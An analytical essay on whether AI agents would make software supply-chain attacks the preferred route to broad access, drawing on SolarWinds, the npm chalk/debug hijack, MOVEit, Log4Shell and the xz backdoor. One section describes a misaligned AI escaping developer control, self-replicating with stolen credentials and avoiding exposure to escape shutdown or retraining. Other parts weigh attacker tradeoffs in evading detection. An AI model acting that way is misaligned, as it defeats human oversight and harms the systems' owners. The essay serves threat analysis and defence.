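# Would AI patience and parallelism make supply-chain attacks the preferred route to broad access?

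## The argument and what it assumes

In a software supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software before it reaches its users, who then install the attacker's code themselves. Security agencies have long treated the most ambitious of these attacks as a tool of governments, because these attacks take skilled people a long time. AI agents, meaning AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or online accounts, have changed what skilled work costs. Some people argue that an AI attacker seeking access to a great many computers would therefore corrupt software that others install rather than break into systems one by one, since it does not tire and can run many operations at once. Parts of this argument are well supported, but others depend on comparisons that its proponents rarely make.

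### How software is put together

Developers build most programs from components other people wrote. Many of these components are open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited for its customers between November 2024 and October 2025. About 98% of them contained open source, and the average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier.

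In an invented example, Calpad is a four-hundred-line library (reusable code) that converts dates between formats. One person wrote it and maintains it in the evenings. A popular library for reading spreadsheets uses Calpad, and Wardbook, a scheduling product that two thousand hospitals run, uses the spreadsheet library. Wardbook's developers chose the spreadsheet library but didn't choose Calpad and may not know it exists, even though its code runs inside every copy of Wardbook.

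Calpad's author is its maintainer, the person who publishes its releases and decides whether to accept changes that strangers propose. Tim Mackey of Black Duck says in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) that the vast majority of projects have fewer than five maintainers. When a new version is ready, the maintainer uploads it to a package registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which developers and their tools download components. Wardbook's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes the product, may then fetch the new version without anyone at the company looking at it. Mackey observes that development teams tend to choose a component once and then stop watching it. Finally, the company sends out an update, and the hospitals install it because it comes from a supplier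 they trust.

An attacker who wants to get into those hospitals can work through this chain. They might win the maintainer's confidence, steal the maintainer's password or break into a build pipeline, then hide code in a release and let the updates carry it. This is a supply-chain compromise. They can also look for a flaw in Wardbook and use it against one hospital after another, which is direct exploitation. The flaw may be a zero-day, which attackers can use before the software's makers know of it or have a fix, or an old one left unpatched. Old flaws are common. Black Duck found four long-fixed flaws in jQuery, a widely used web library, each still present in 25% to 28% of the codebases it audited.

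Official definitions of a supply-chain attack vary in breadth. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines one as an intrusion into a vendor's network that corrupts the software before customers receive it. But it also lists malicious code in open-source libraries among the common techniques, so a broader definition is more useful: corrupting software, or the means of building or delivering it, so that users install the attacker's code. Even this definition excludes an honest mistake in Calpad. Thousands of products might inherit the mistake, and security companies often classify such cases as "supply-chain risk", but an attacker who uses it is exploiting a flaw directly.

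In practice attackers mix the two routes. An attacker can use a zero-day to break into a vendor and then corrupt its updates. In the 2020 SolarWinds operation, intruders put a backdoor (a hidden means of entry) in the updates of a network-management product, but CISA notes that they reached a limited number of their victims by other means.

### The five premises

The fullest published version of the argument is probably Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, which discusses a post from the site FastCode. The post starts from the attack on xz, a compression library. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attacker spent more than two years as a diligent contributor before planting a backdoor. FastCode claims that language models can now write the helpful patches that earn such trust, keep up convincing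 personas, and run campaigns against dozens of projects in parallel, applying lessons from each campaign to the others. Building a reputation would then take months or weeks instead of years.

Moody concludes that attacks like this could become routine. That is a weaker claim than the claim that an AI attacker would prefer them. A method can become much more common and still be the second choice, if some other method gets cheaper faster. The stronger claim needs five premises:

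1. One supply-chain compromise opens more systems than one exploit (a working method of using a flaw).
2. Human time and labour were what limited such operations.
3. AI removes those limits.
4. AI does not cheapen the rival routes as much.
5. Code review and defenders' own AI do not cancel the gain.

Therefore an AI seeking broad access would prefer the supply chain.

The case for premise 1 rests on what happens after a release. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, points out that successful releases flow automatically from a registry to developers' machines, build pipelines and other software, so the attacker need not find and attack each victim. CISA adds that many commercial products run with high privileges on a customer's network and stay in frequent contact with the vendor, so a corrupted update can reach the network and act with those privileges. But some exploits also reach very far, so premise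 1 is safest as a claim about typical cases. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* uses the term "elite exploits" for rare ones that give high privileges on widely used software, and worms (programs that spread by themselves) can carry them across the world. The paper estimates the damage from two worms of 2017 at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. NotPetya doesn't clearly support either side, since its makers first delivered it through an update to Ukrainian tax software and it then spread well beyond Ukraine.

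Premise 2 has official backing. CISA wrote in 2021 that supply-chain attacks usually demand technical aptitude and "long-term commitment", and that state-backed groups were therefore more likely than criminals to carry out prolonged ones. That commitment includes both hours of skilled work and months of waiting before the work yields anything. Simpler supply-chain attacks need little of either. CISA's examples include twelve malicious Python libraries that researchers found in 2018, with names such as "diango" and "djago" to catch developers who mistyped "django". Such attacks don't require patience, so the premise applies to the slow operations that target trusted projects.

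There is also some reason to doubt that a shortage of labour held back the richest attackers. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, wrote that he did not believe xz was the only attempt of its kind and that he thought others had succeeded, but he gave no evidence of particular cases. If he is right, some governments could already afford the people. A reader commenting under the Techdirt article argued that organisations that do this sort of thing have the budget to hire human impostors and could have done so for decades. Cheap labour might change little for them, and whatever held them back, perhaps fear of discovery or a shortage of worthwhile targets, would remain.

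The evidence on premise 3 has changed quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) anticipated that AI might soon do all the human work in an attack except describing targets and objectives. The following month, the developer chris_se (2025) was far more sceptical, judging in *"AI" alarmism* that language models were "very far away" from pulling off an operation like xz. That was a fair judgement of the code that models were producing then. But Gooding reports that by the summer of 2026 an AI agent in a British government test had invented several identities and tried to persuade a real maintainer to accept malware, though the maintainer refused. The labour half of premise 3 therefore looks strong, but the waiting half is less clear. An AI agent does not get bored, but it cannot shorten the wait if trust depends on elapsed time. FastCode's "months or weeks" holds only if maintainers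 base their trust mainly on how much good work a contributor does, and little on how long the contributor has been around.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which the published versions tend to leave out. Suppose, with invented figures, that before AI a supply-chain compromise cost an attacker $100 for each computer they could use, and direct exploitation cost $50. If AI makes the first ten times cheaper and the second four times cheaper, the costs become $10 and $12.50, and the supply chain is the cheaper route. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, direct exploitation still costs half as much. In general, if supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation start at costs *S* and *D*, and AI divides those costs by *s* and *d*, the supply chain becomes the cheaper route only if *s*/*d* is greater than *S*/*D*. Showing that AI makes supply-chain attacks cheap establishes that *s* is large,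 but the comparison also depends on *d*.

There are good reasons to think *d* is large too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that taking a program apart, building an exploit and checking that it works are fixed costs, about the same for a program with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. AI agents lower these fixed costs, which makes the many small, poorly maintained systems worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that as each further attack gets cheaper, organisations that were once not worth an attacker's time become viable targets. One Techdirt commenter thought it would be a lot harder to train an AI for a long infiltration than to train it to find existing bugs. Another doubted this, because an attacker can study the code for as long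 as it likes before acting.

Premise 5 is also a comparison, because the argument depends on whether defenders close off direct exploitation or supply-chain attacks faster. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from an industry body for open-source security, says that AI-generated security reports improved markedly a few months into 2026, after a flood of worthless ones, and describes the tools as good enough to speed up security work for overstretched maintainers. Much of that work is finding and fixing accidental flaws, which is a different task from spotting a change that a contributor has made harmful on purpose. Fixing accidental flaws leaves fewer for attackers to exploit directly, so better defence of this sort could push them towards the supply chain.

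### What "preferred" means

Even if all five premises hold, they mostly concern reach and cost, and an attacker has other things to think about. To say that an attacker prefers a route is to say that the route comes out ahead once the attacker has weighed six criteria:

- cost: the money, computing power and labour that an operation uses up, with failed attempts included;
- chance of success: how likely an attempt is to produce working access at all;
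- speed: the time from the first step to that access;
- usable access: the number of systems the attacker can exploit before defenders find and remove it;
- choice of victim: how far the attacker can decide whose systems it opens;
- risk of exposure: the chance that someone discovers the operation, and what else the discovery would reveal about the attacker.

Usable access can be far smaller than one-to-many reach, the number of systems a single compromise could open in principle. Corrupting Calpad could open systems at two thousand hospitals. If three hundred of them install the bad update before a developer notices something odd, and the attacker has had time to work through forty, the usable access is forty hospitals. The attacker would have gained as much by using a flaw in Wardbook against forty hospitals directly.

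Broader reach also gives attackers less choice of victim and a greater risk of exposure. According to CISA, they usually gain first access fairly indiscriminately, then select the victims they care about. Someone targeting a single hospital must therefore send the corrupted update to all two thousand, and an administrator at any one of them may inspect it closely.

### Three kinds of attacker

Different attackers weigh the criteria differently. A spy agency typically wants to stay inside particular networks for a long time without being detected. It cares a great deal about choice of victim and risk of exposure, but little about money or, outside a crisis, speed. The SolarWinds intruders fit this pattern, since they were patient, left few traces and followed up only on selected victims. The enormous reach of a supply-chain compromise is partly a drawback for such an agency.

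A criminal group wants to be paid. It cares about cost, speed and the chance of success, and it can tolerate discovery once the money has arrived, provided nobody can trace the people involved. It is also much less particular about its victims than a spy agency is, so it values reach more. But the same indifference draws it to the many badly defended systems that are newly practical to attack, and those require no infiltration. CISA found that criminals succeeded at the less complex supply-chain attacks, so a criminal group has quick options for both supply-chain and direct attacks.

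The third kind is a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. Its reasons for wanting broad access are more speculative. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) models a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer's control and gathers computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. Over several weeks, the agent in its scenario requests extra computing power through legitimate-looking channels, copies itself to outside cloud services with stolen credentials and earns money by reporting software flaws for rewards. A handful of well-supplied accounts would be enough for those steps. Thousands of machines would be more useful to an AI with larger ambitions, or one that wanted too many copies of itself in different places for anyone to remove. Either way, the risk of exposure probably matters more to a misaligned AI than to the other two. A spy agency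 that loses an operation can start another, but developers who discover that their AI is misaligned may shut it down or retrain it.

The argument covers both people who use AI and an AI that acts on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes this distinction for self-copying agents. According to the paper, states and criminals have reasons to deploy them, including collecting intelligence, evading sanctions and keeping a foothold in a network while defenders try to clear it. An AI acting on its own initiative faces additional barriers, and the evidence that one would try is thinner. The paper cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. People who deploy an agent can also supply the money, computers and identities that an AI on its own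 would have to obtain first, so the same route can be much easier for them.

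## Reach: how many systems one compromise opens

The usual evidence for premise 1, the claim about reach, is a large number, such as 18,000 customers who downloaded a corrupted update or two billion downloads a week. Those numbers measure one-to-many reach. To get from reach to usable access, start with the systems that depend on the corrupted component and then subtract, in order:

1. systems that do not install the bad version while it is available;
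2. systems on which the malicious code never runs, or cannot do its work;
3. systems that the attacker has no wish to enter;
4. systems that defenders close before the attacker gets to them.

If *N* systems depend on the component, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of systems that each step leaves, usable access is *N* × *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*. Because the shares multiply, ordinary losses at each step soon leave only a small fraction of the systems. If each step halves the number, an attacker who corrupts a component on 10,000 systems ends up using 625. The attacker sets *c*, though, so a low *c* may only mean the attacker was selective.

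### SolarWinds

After the discovery, SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 customers of Orion, its network-management product, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Up to 18,000 of them had downloaded a corrupted version. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains most of the gap between that figure and the number of customers hacked through the corrupted version, which the company put at fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Among the servers that were online, a sample of DNS data (records of the internet addresses that computers look up) suggested that only a very small proportion communicated with the intruders' control server.

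The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gave a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The difference may come from victims the intruders reached without Orion. By either count, the intruders pursued about 0.6% of the customers who downloaded the update and 0.3% of those who owned the product.

The other 99% of the reach may still have had value. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021) with the FBI and other agencies judged the operation to be intelligence gathering, and spies had no use for most of Orion's customers. The hundred or so victims are therefore a minimum for usable access. The maximum is the number of customers who ran the corrupted version on a connected server, which SolarWinds did not give but could be in the thousands.

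Pursuing thousands, however, would have taken more skilled work and made detection more likely, because each intrusion gave another set of defenders a chance to notice. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 because the intruders had broken into FireEye itself. AI agents could do much of the skilled work, but each extra victim would still add to the risk of detection.

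The number of victims also understates what the intruders gained. According to the White House, many of the companies were technology firms whose products could be used for further intrusions. Intruders can use a compromise of such a firm to start the next one. Multiplying shares doesn't account for this.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before they tested their method in October 2019. The corrupted releases came out between March and June 2020, so the intruders spent at least fourteen months preparing, and about nine more months passed before anyone noticed.

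### chalk and debug

The hijack of chalk and debug had far greater reach but gained the attackers almost nothing. Both are small JavaScript packages. Chalk colours text on a programmer's screen, and debug prints diagnostic messages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that on September 8, 2025, attackers tricked the developer Josh Junon into entering his npm login on a fake site. They then added malicious code to at least 18 packages he helped maintain, which together had more than two billion downloads a week.

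The bad versions were available for about two hours. If downloads were spread evenly through the week, two hours would account for about 24 million downloads. But download counts are a poor measure of how many systems were reached, because one build pipeline may fetch the same package many times a day, and many projects use a lockfile, a list of exact versions to install, so they keep fetching the old version after a new one appears.

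Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives a better measure, based on the cloud-security company's own monitoring data. Before the attack, 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the packages. Within two hours, at least 10% contained the malicious code. That is still a fast spread, although about nine in ten environments did not receive the code.

The attackers then gained very little from the code. It ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to addresses the attackers controlled. A theft required a developer to build the bad version into a website and a visitor to load the page and send cryptocurrency. The code gave the attackers no lasting access to the servers that delivered it, and it didn't report where it was running. The Security Alliance, a group that responds to cryptocurrency thefts, counted about five cents of ether and $20 of a minor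 coin stolen on the first day, according to The Defiant's *npm supply chain attack on crypto*. Wiz concluded that the main harm was the hours companies spent checking whether they had the code.

Most of this loss came from the attackers' choice of payload, so it is a poor measure of what the same access could have yielded. Philippe Caturegli of the security firm Seralys told Krebs on Security that the attack could easily have been much worse. The same article describes an attack two weeks or so earlier on nx, a development toolkit with up to six million weekly downloads. That malicious code searched developers' machines for passwords and access keys. Stolen keys change the last step of the calculation because they work until their owners replace them, while the registry can remove a bad release within hours. If the chalk and debug attackers had collected keys from even a small part of that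 10%, they could have kept usable access for weeks after the malicious releases were gone.

### The time a bad release stays available

The share of systems that install a corrupted version depends on how quickly users update and how quickly someone catches it. Users often update quickly. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 50% of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of their release. An organisation counts towards that figure if it takes even a few of its libraries that fast, so the figure does not mean that half would install any particular bad release.

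Defenders have responded with cooldowns, settings that make a developer's tools ignore any version younger than a set age. The engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including xz and the chalk and debug hijack. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to do damage, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Woodruff therefore recommends a seven-day cooldown and, according to LWN, urges open-source projects to set it up in the tools that manage their dependencies.

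*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Even a strict one-day wait before adopting new versions would have kept out 36 of those releases. Such waits are becoming normal. In July 2026 Dependabot, a widely used tool that proposes updates, began to hold back new versions for three days by default, according to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a review by Google's threat analysts.

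These results are biased because a study of known attacks includes only those that somebody caught. A cooldown works if someone finds the malicious code during the wait, but an attacker can publish a package that doesn't contain any. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes packages that are harmless as published but take instructions from an outside server. Whoever controls the server can make every installed copy malicious at once, without a new release for a cooldown to delay. Cooldowns therefore cut the reach of hurried attackers much more than that of patient ones, and their wider use would favor slow operations over quick hijacks.

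### Flaws that open thousands of systems

AWS argues that corrupting a few popular packages is far more efficient for a group seeking money than attacking organisations one at a time. That is surely right, but direct exploitation can also hit many organisations at once.

In May 2023 the criminal group Clop used a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, which companies use to exchange large files. Within days it had copied data from servers around the world, and the victims eventually numbered more than 2,000 organisations. Many of them had never run MOVEit, but Clop took their records from a payroll or pension company that did. Clop hit some twenty times as many organisations as the SolarWinds intruders pursued, but it generally got the files on one server, while the SolarWinds intruders could read email and documents across a victim's network.

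Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, reached even further. It was in Log4j, an open-source component that Java programs use to record events. Like the imagined mistake in Calpad, the flaw was accidental, and a huge number of products had inherited it. An attacker could take control of many of those products by getting them to record specially written text. Criminals and governments began using the flaw almost immediately, while many companies were still working out which of their products contained Log4j.

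Direct exploitation also reaches fewer systems than the number running the affected software, but for different reasons. An attacker with a zero-day does not have to wait for anyone to update, since every copy of the affected version is already vulnerable. But the attacker usually has to be able to send something to the system, and a well-run company makes most of its computers unreachable from the public internet. A corrupted update avoids this obstacle because the company itself brings the update into its network. This advantage is limited, as the SolarWinds figures show, because the backdoor still needed an outgoing connection to be useful.

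Premise 1 therefore holds when a popular component is compared with an ordinary flaw, but not when an ordinary component is compared with a flaw like Log4Shell. An attacker choosing a route compares the best opportunity it can actually get on each. Flaws with Log4Shell's reach are rare, but so are chances to corrupt a product like Orion. Vanderlee and Carrera judge that compromises of commercial vendors remain rare and that most recent ones were deliberately narrow. Compromises of open-source packages are much more common and take far less planning, but defenders usually find them sooner.

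### Who holds the access

An attacker who plants a backdoor can prevent others from using it. The one in xz accepted only commands signed with a secret cryptographic key, so another hacker who discovered it could not have used it. An attacker who finds a flaw can't restrict it this way. They may be the only one who knows about it while it is a zero-day, for a period that varies greatly from flaw to flaw, but anyone else who studies the same software can find it too. Once Log4Shell was public, rival attackers were breaking into the same machines, and each careless intruder made it more likely that the owner would investigate and shut all of them out.

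Exclusive access matters most to an attacker who wants to stay in a network, such as a spy agency or a misaligned AI, because a ransomware gang there would draw attention to both intruders.

However, an investigator who finds the lock will know that an attacker put it there, because nobody writes one by accident, and will look for whatever else that attacker touched. A planted flaw that resembles an honest mistake is easier to explain away, but anyone can use it. Some supply-chain attackers also leave what they steal open to others. In the nx attack, according to Krebs on Security, the malicious code posted each victim's stolen keys on a public page, where anyone could copy them.

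### Scalable and targeted attacks

In 2010, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley distinguished scalable attacks from targeted ones, which helps explain why the chalk and debug compromise reached so many systems but made little money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls an attack scalable if aiming it at more people adds little to its cost. Phishing is the standard example. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's report on his talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim and reaches far fewer people, so each victim must be worth much more than average, and the attacker must be able to identify such victims in advance. Herley points out that wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average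 wealth.

Supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation can each be scalable or targeted. The chalk and debug hijack was scalable throughout, since the code ran without any action by the attackers, and it earned about $20. Clop's theft from MOVEit servers, which used direct exploitation, was also largely scalable because the same scripted steps worked on each server. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a highly targeted supply-chain compromise, in which a North Korean group compromised one developer's machine at a cryptocurrency company and altered the company's software to affect transactions by a single customer. That attack brought in an estimated $1.4 billion.

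SolarWinds combined the two. Delivering the update to another customer took the intruders no extra work, but entering that customer's network did. In a later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argues that attackers who are after money need either scalable costs or an efficient way to find worthwhile victims in a large population. A corrupted update can help them find those victims even when the attack that follows is not scalable. In the 2026 compromise of DAEMON Tools, a program for handling disk images, the malicious code surveyed every machine it landed on, and the attackers sent further malware only to the few that interested them. Much of the value of broad reach may come from being able to select targets this way.

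The distinction also shows which savings from AI would favour the supply chain. Suppose an attack has a fixed cost and a further cost for each system used. To take invented figures, a supply-chain compromise costs $200,000 to set up and $20 per system, while direct exploitation costs $20,000 to set up and $200 per system. The supply chain is then cheaper for anyone who will use more than 1,000 systems, because at 1,000 the $180 saved on each system adds up to the extra $180,000 in setup costs.

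If AI divides only the set-up costs by ten, the threshold falls to 100 systems, and many more attackers should choose the supply chain. If it divides only the cost per system by ten, the saving per system shrinks to $18 and the threshold rises to 10,000, because an attacker who can cheaply break into systems one by one gains less from avoiding that work. If it divides everything by ten, the threshold stays the same. Only systems the attacker gains usable access to count towards the threshold. If one dependent system in ten installs the bad version in time, an attacker who needs 1,000 systems must corrupt a component that at least 10,000 depend on, and more if there are further losses.

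### The two routes compared

The table compares both routes on the six criteria. The entries describe what is typical, and the cases above include exceptions to several of them.

| Criterion | Supply-chain compromise | Direct exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | From one phishing email to more than a year inside a vendor; delivery to each further system is nearly free | Finding or buying a flaw, then work on each system, which is small if scripted and large if done by hand |
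| Chance of success | Depends on fooling one maintainer or breaking into one vendor; a failure there yields nothing | Depends on having a working flaw; one failed target leaves the rest available |
| Speed | Hours for a hijacked package; at least fourteen months before the first corrupted release at SolarWinds | Days once the attacker has the flaw, as with MOVEit |
| Usable access | A small part of a very large reach; includes systems that strangers cannot contact from the internet | Usually narrower, but thousands of organisations for the best flaws; mostly systems exposed to the internet |
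| Choice of victim | Poor at delivery; good afterwards if the code identifies where it has landed | Good among the systems the attacker can contact |
| Risk of exposure | Every recipient can inspect the code, and one discovery can end the whole operation | Each use may reveal the flaw, and other attackers using it may alert defenders |

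## The xz operation and what it cost

The xz attack is the clearest known example of the slow operations that premise 2 describes, in which the attacker earns a position of trust before using it. Most of the work took place on public mailing lists and in public code, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much effort the attack took and consider which parts of that effort AI would reduce.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

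In 2021 xz had a single maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had helped design its file format in the 2000s and worked unpaid. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the start of the operation to October 29, 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first patch (a proposed change), a harmless settings file for text editors. Jia Tan went on to send more small, useful patches, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022.

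In April a stranger named Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. In May another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do for it. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By December 30, 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to xz directly.

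Jia Tan was a false contributor, an attacker's account posing as an independent volunteer. Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, extra accounts that the same operator used to support Jia Tan. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the complaining users' Proton Mail accounts seemed new, because their encryption keys dated from the day of their first message or a few days before. Users can replace those keys, however, so the accounts may have been older. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a study of the project's full public record, found other accounts with similarly narrow interests but no direct links between them.

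The supporting accounts, whoever ran them, did very little. Cox dates only seven messages from Kumar and Ens to the two months of pressure. One person could have written them all in an afternoon. The messages may have worked so well because Collin was already short of time and Jia Tan was already helping him.

### The backdoor and its discovery

Jia Tan published the first release with the backdoor, version 5.6.0, on February 24, 2024. A second, on March 9, corrected errors the first had caused. The backdoor affected OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could run any command on an affected server without logging in. Because OpenSSH has full control of the machine it runs on, the attacker's code "could have done anything," as Schneier (2024) writes in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*.

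The releases still had to get into Linux distributions, the complete systems that groups such as Debian and Fedora assemble from thousands of packages. Jia Tan wrote to a Red Hat employee to get the new version into Fedora. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed a change to xz in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on. That account now asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and several unknown accounts supported the request. On March 28 Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1 too.

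*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. This figure measures how deeply xz is embedded, but it can't be converted into a number of computers. The backdoor worked only on distributions that had modified OpenSSH in a way that made it load xz. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had done so, while Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not. Even so, *OpenSSH Backdoors* (2024), by the security firm Isosceles, concludes that the attacker could eventually have gained access to every machine running OpenSSH on distributions with this modification. The Intercept puts the total in the millions.

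Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, prevented this. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processing power. A failed login that had taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to xz itself. He told Debian and other distributions privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day.

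By then the bad releases had been available for 33 days, much longer than the seven-day cooldown that some engineers recommend. But the distributions had put them mostly into test versions. Distributions take months to move new software into the stable versions that most servers run, which in practice is a very long cooldown. The backdoor could have given access to millions of machines, but Przymus and Durieux know of no one who used it.

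Schneier describes the discovery of the xz backdoor as more or less accidental, and Freund could easily have ignored a half-second delay. But Isosceles points out that so many people use OpenSSH that somebody is likely to notice when it behaves oddly. The firm compares xz with a 2002 attack in which intruders replaced copies of OpenSSH's source code on the server that distributed them. A developer caught that one quickly because the files no longer matched their recorded checksums (short codes that change if a file changes). Still, Isosceles suspects that the xz backdoor might have lasted a long time if it hadn't slowed logins down.

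The attacker could pick victims one at a time and leave every other machine alone, an unusual degree of control for a supply-chain compromise. But the code still had to run on the machines of people the attacker had no interest in, and Freund was apparently one of them.

### Eight malicious commits

Almost everything Jia Tan did for xz was real work. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight commits (recorded changes to the code), all from 2024, contained malicious material. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), says in *xz backdoor* that he would have had to delete eight commits to remove the malicious files. Between becoming co-maintainer in 2023 and the discovery of the backdoor, Jia Tan made 404 commits and Collin made 283, according to a University of Calgary course page. About 2% of Jia Tan's commits in that period were therefore malicious.

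Eight is a minimum, because it excludes a part of the backdoor that Jia Tan added to the published releases but not to the project's public code, and a February change that disabled a security feature. In November 2021, the same account also changed another project, libarchive, replacing a function with a less safe one. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques*, consider it uncertain whether that change had anything to do with xz.

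After the discovery, Collin reviewed each of Jia Tan's commits. In his notes on the website of Tukaani, the group behind xz, he marked nearly all of them as fine. Some had ordinary bugs, and a few added things he thought useless but had accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. The first commit that prepared for the backdoor dates from January 2024. Collin published the finished review and clean new releases on May 29, two months after Freund's warning.

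Jia Tan's legitimate work was also fairly undemanding. Przymus and Durieux found that most of it was documentation and translation, and they suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation for unfamiliar languages. Jia Tan also ran a grammar checker over the code and documentation to find things to fix, answered users' questions and announced releases. Language models could do most of this cheaply now, and could have done much of it in 2024, so this part of the labour was getting cheaper before AI agents could run an operation themselves.

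### Labour

The operation lasted 29 months from the first patch to the discovery. Nobody outside it knows how many people took part. If we assume it used the equivalent of half a person to two people working full time, the labour came to 1.2 to 4.8 person-years. At an assumed salary of $200,000 a year, that would cost roughly $0.24 million to $0.97 million.

The public record allows a partial check on them. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan produced more than 500 patches across several projects. If each took half a day, including discussion, they add up to about 250 working days, or 1.1 person-years. Designing and testing the backdoor would have needed a programmer with much rarer skills. Allowing six months to a year for that brings the total to between 1.6 and 2.1 person-years, or about $320,000 to $420,000.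 Half a day per patch may be too long for fixing a typo and too short for writing difficult code.

Published estimates of the operation's cost are hard to find. A reader commenting under LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024) guessed that it took one "star" programmer and some other team members, working part-time for several years. The reader thought a medium-sized company that sells hacking tools could have managed it. That fits the range above, but it is one person's guess and doesn't include a dollar figure.

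These sums leave out failed attempts. If one operation in five produced a backdoored release, and failures cost as much as successes, each such release would cost between $1.2 million and $4.8 million. Most failures would probably end sooner and cost less, for instance when a maintainer ignores a newcomer. Lins and colleagues observe that bribing an existing maintainer could cost less than building up a false one, although the maintainer might refuse and tell people about the offer.

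Even the highest of these figures is small for a government. If the backdoor had reached a million servers, the $0.97 million estimate would come to less than a dollar per server. This supports the earlier doubt that wages held back well-funded spy agencies. A shortage of people who could build the backdoor may have mattered more, and AI could relieve that shortage too. For a small criminal group, half a million dollars and more than two years without income is a serious obstacle, so cheaper labour would make more difference to it.

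### Calendar time

The operation also lasted 29 months, which its cost in money does not reflect. Jia Tan took 14 months to gain direct access to the code, and almost 14 more passed before the first backdoored release. AI would probably affect these two periods differently.

The length of the first period depended on Collin. A faster programmer could have sent him more patches, but he would still have had to find time to read them and decide that he trusted their author. Kumar and Ens may have shortened this period by pressuring him, but their messages looked suspicious afterwards.

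The second period is harder to explain, because Jia Tan already had the access. Some of it may have been spent on engineering, such as Hans Jansen's change, which arrived in June 2023. AI agents could speed up that kind of work. Some of it may have been deliberate delay. Przymus and Durieux note that the attack coincided with preparations for new Red Hat and Debian releases, when xz was busy and a new version would have looked normal. If engineering filled most of the second period, an AI attacker might have finished the whole operation in about a year and a half. The attacker would also have had to win Collin's trust much faster than Jia Tan did to finish in the "months or weeks" that FastCode predicts.

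### Losing everything at the end

An operation like this one gives the attacker nothing until its last stage, when most of the money has already been spent. In the xz case, someone who didn't suspect an attack nearly closed the route at that point.

OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but on the affected distributions it was connected to systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems, and systemd's library loaded xz. On February 29, 2024, five days after the first backdoored release, a developer proposed that systemd load compression libraries such as xz only when it needed them, to shrink the files that Linux uses at start-up. The project accepted the change on March 5. According to a message that month on the development list of Fedora (2024), the change "would have prevented this backdoor from working". As distributions adopted the new systemd over time,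 the backdoor, which had taken more than two years of work, would have stopped reaching OpenSSH.

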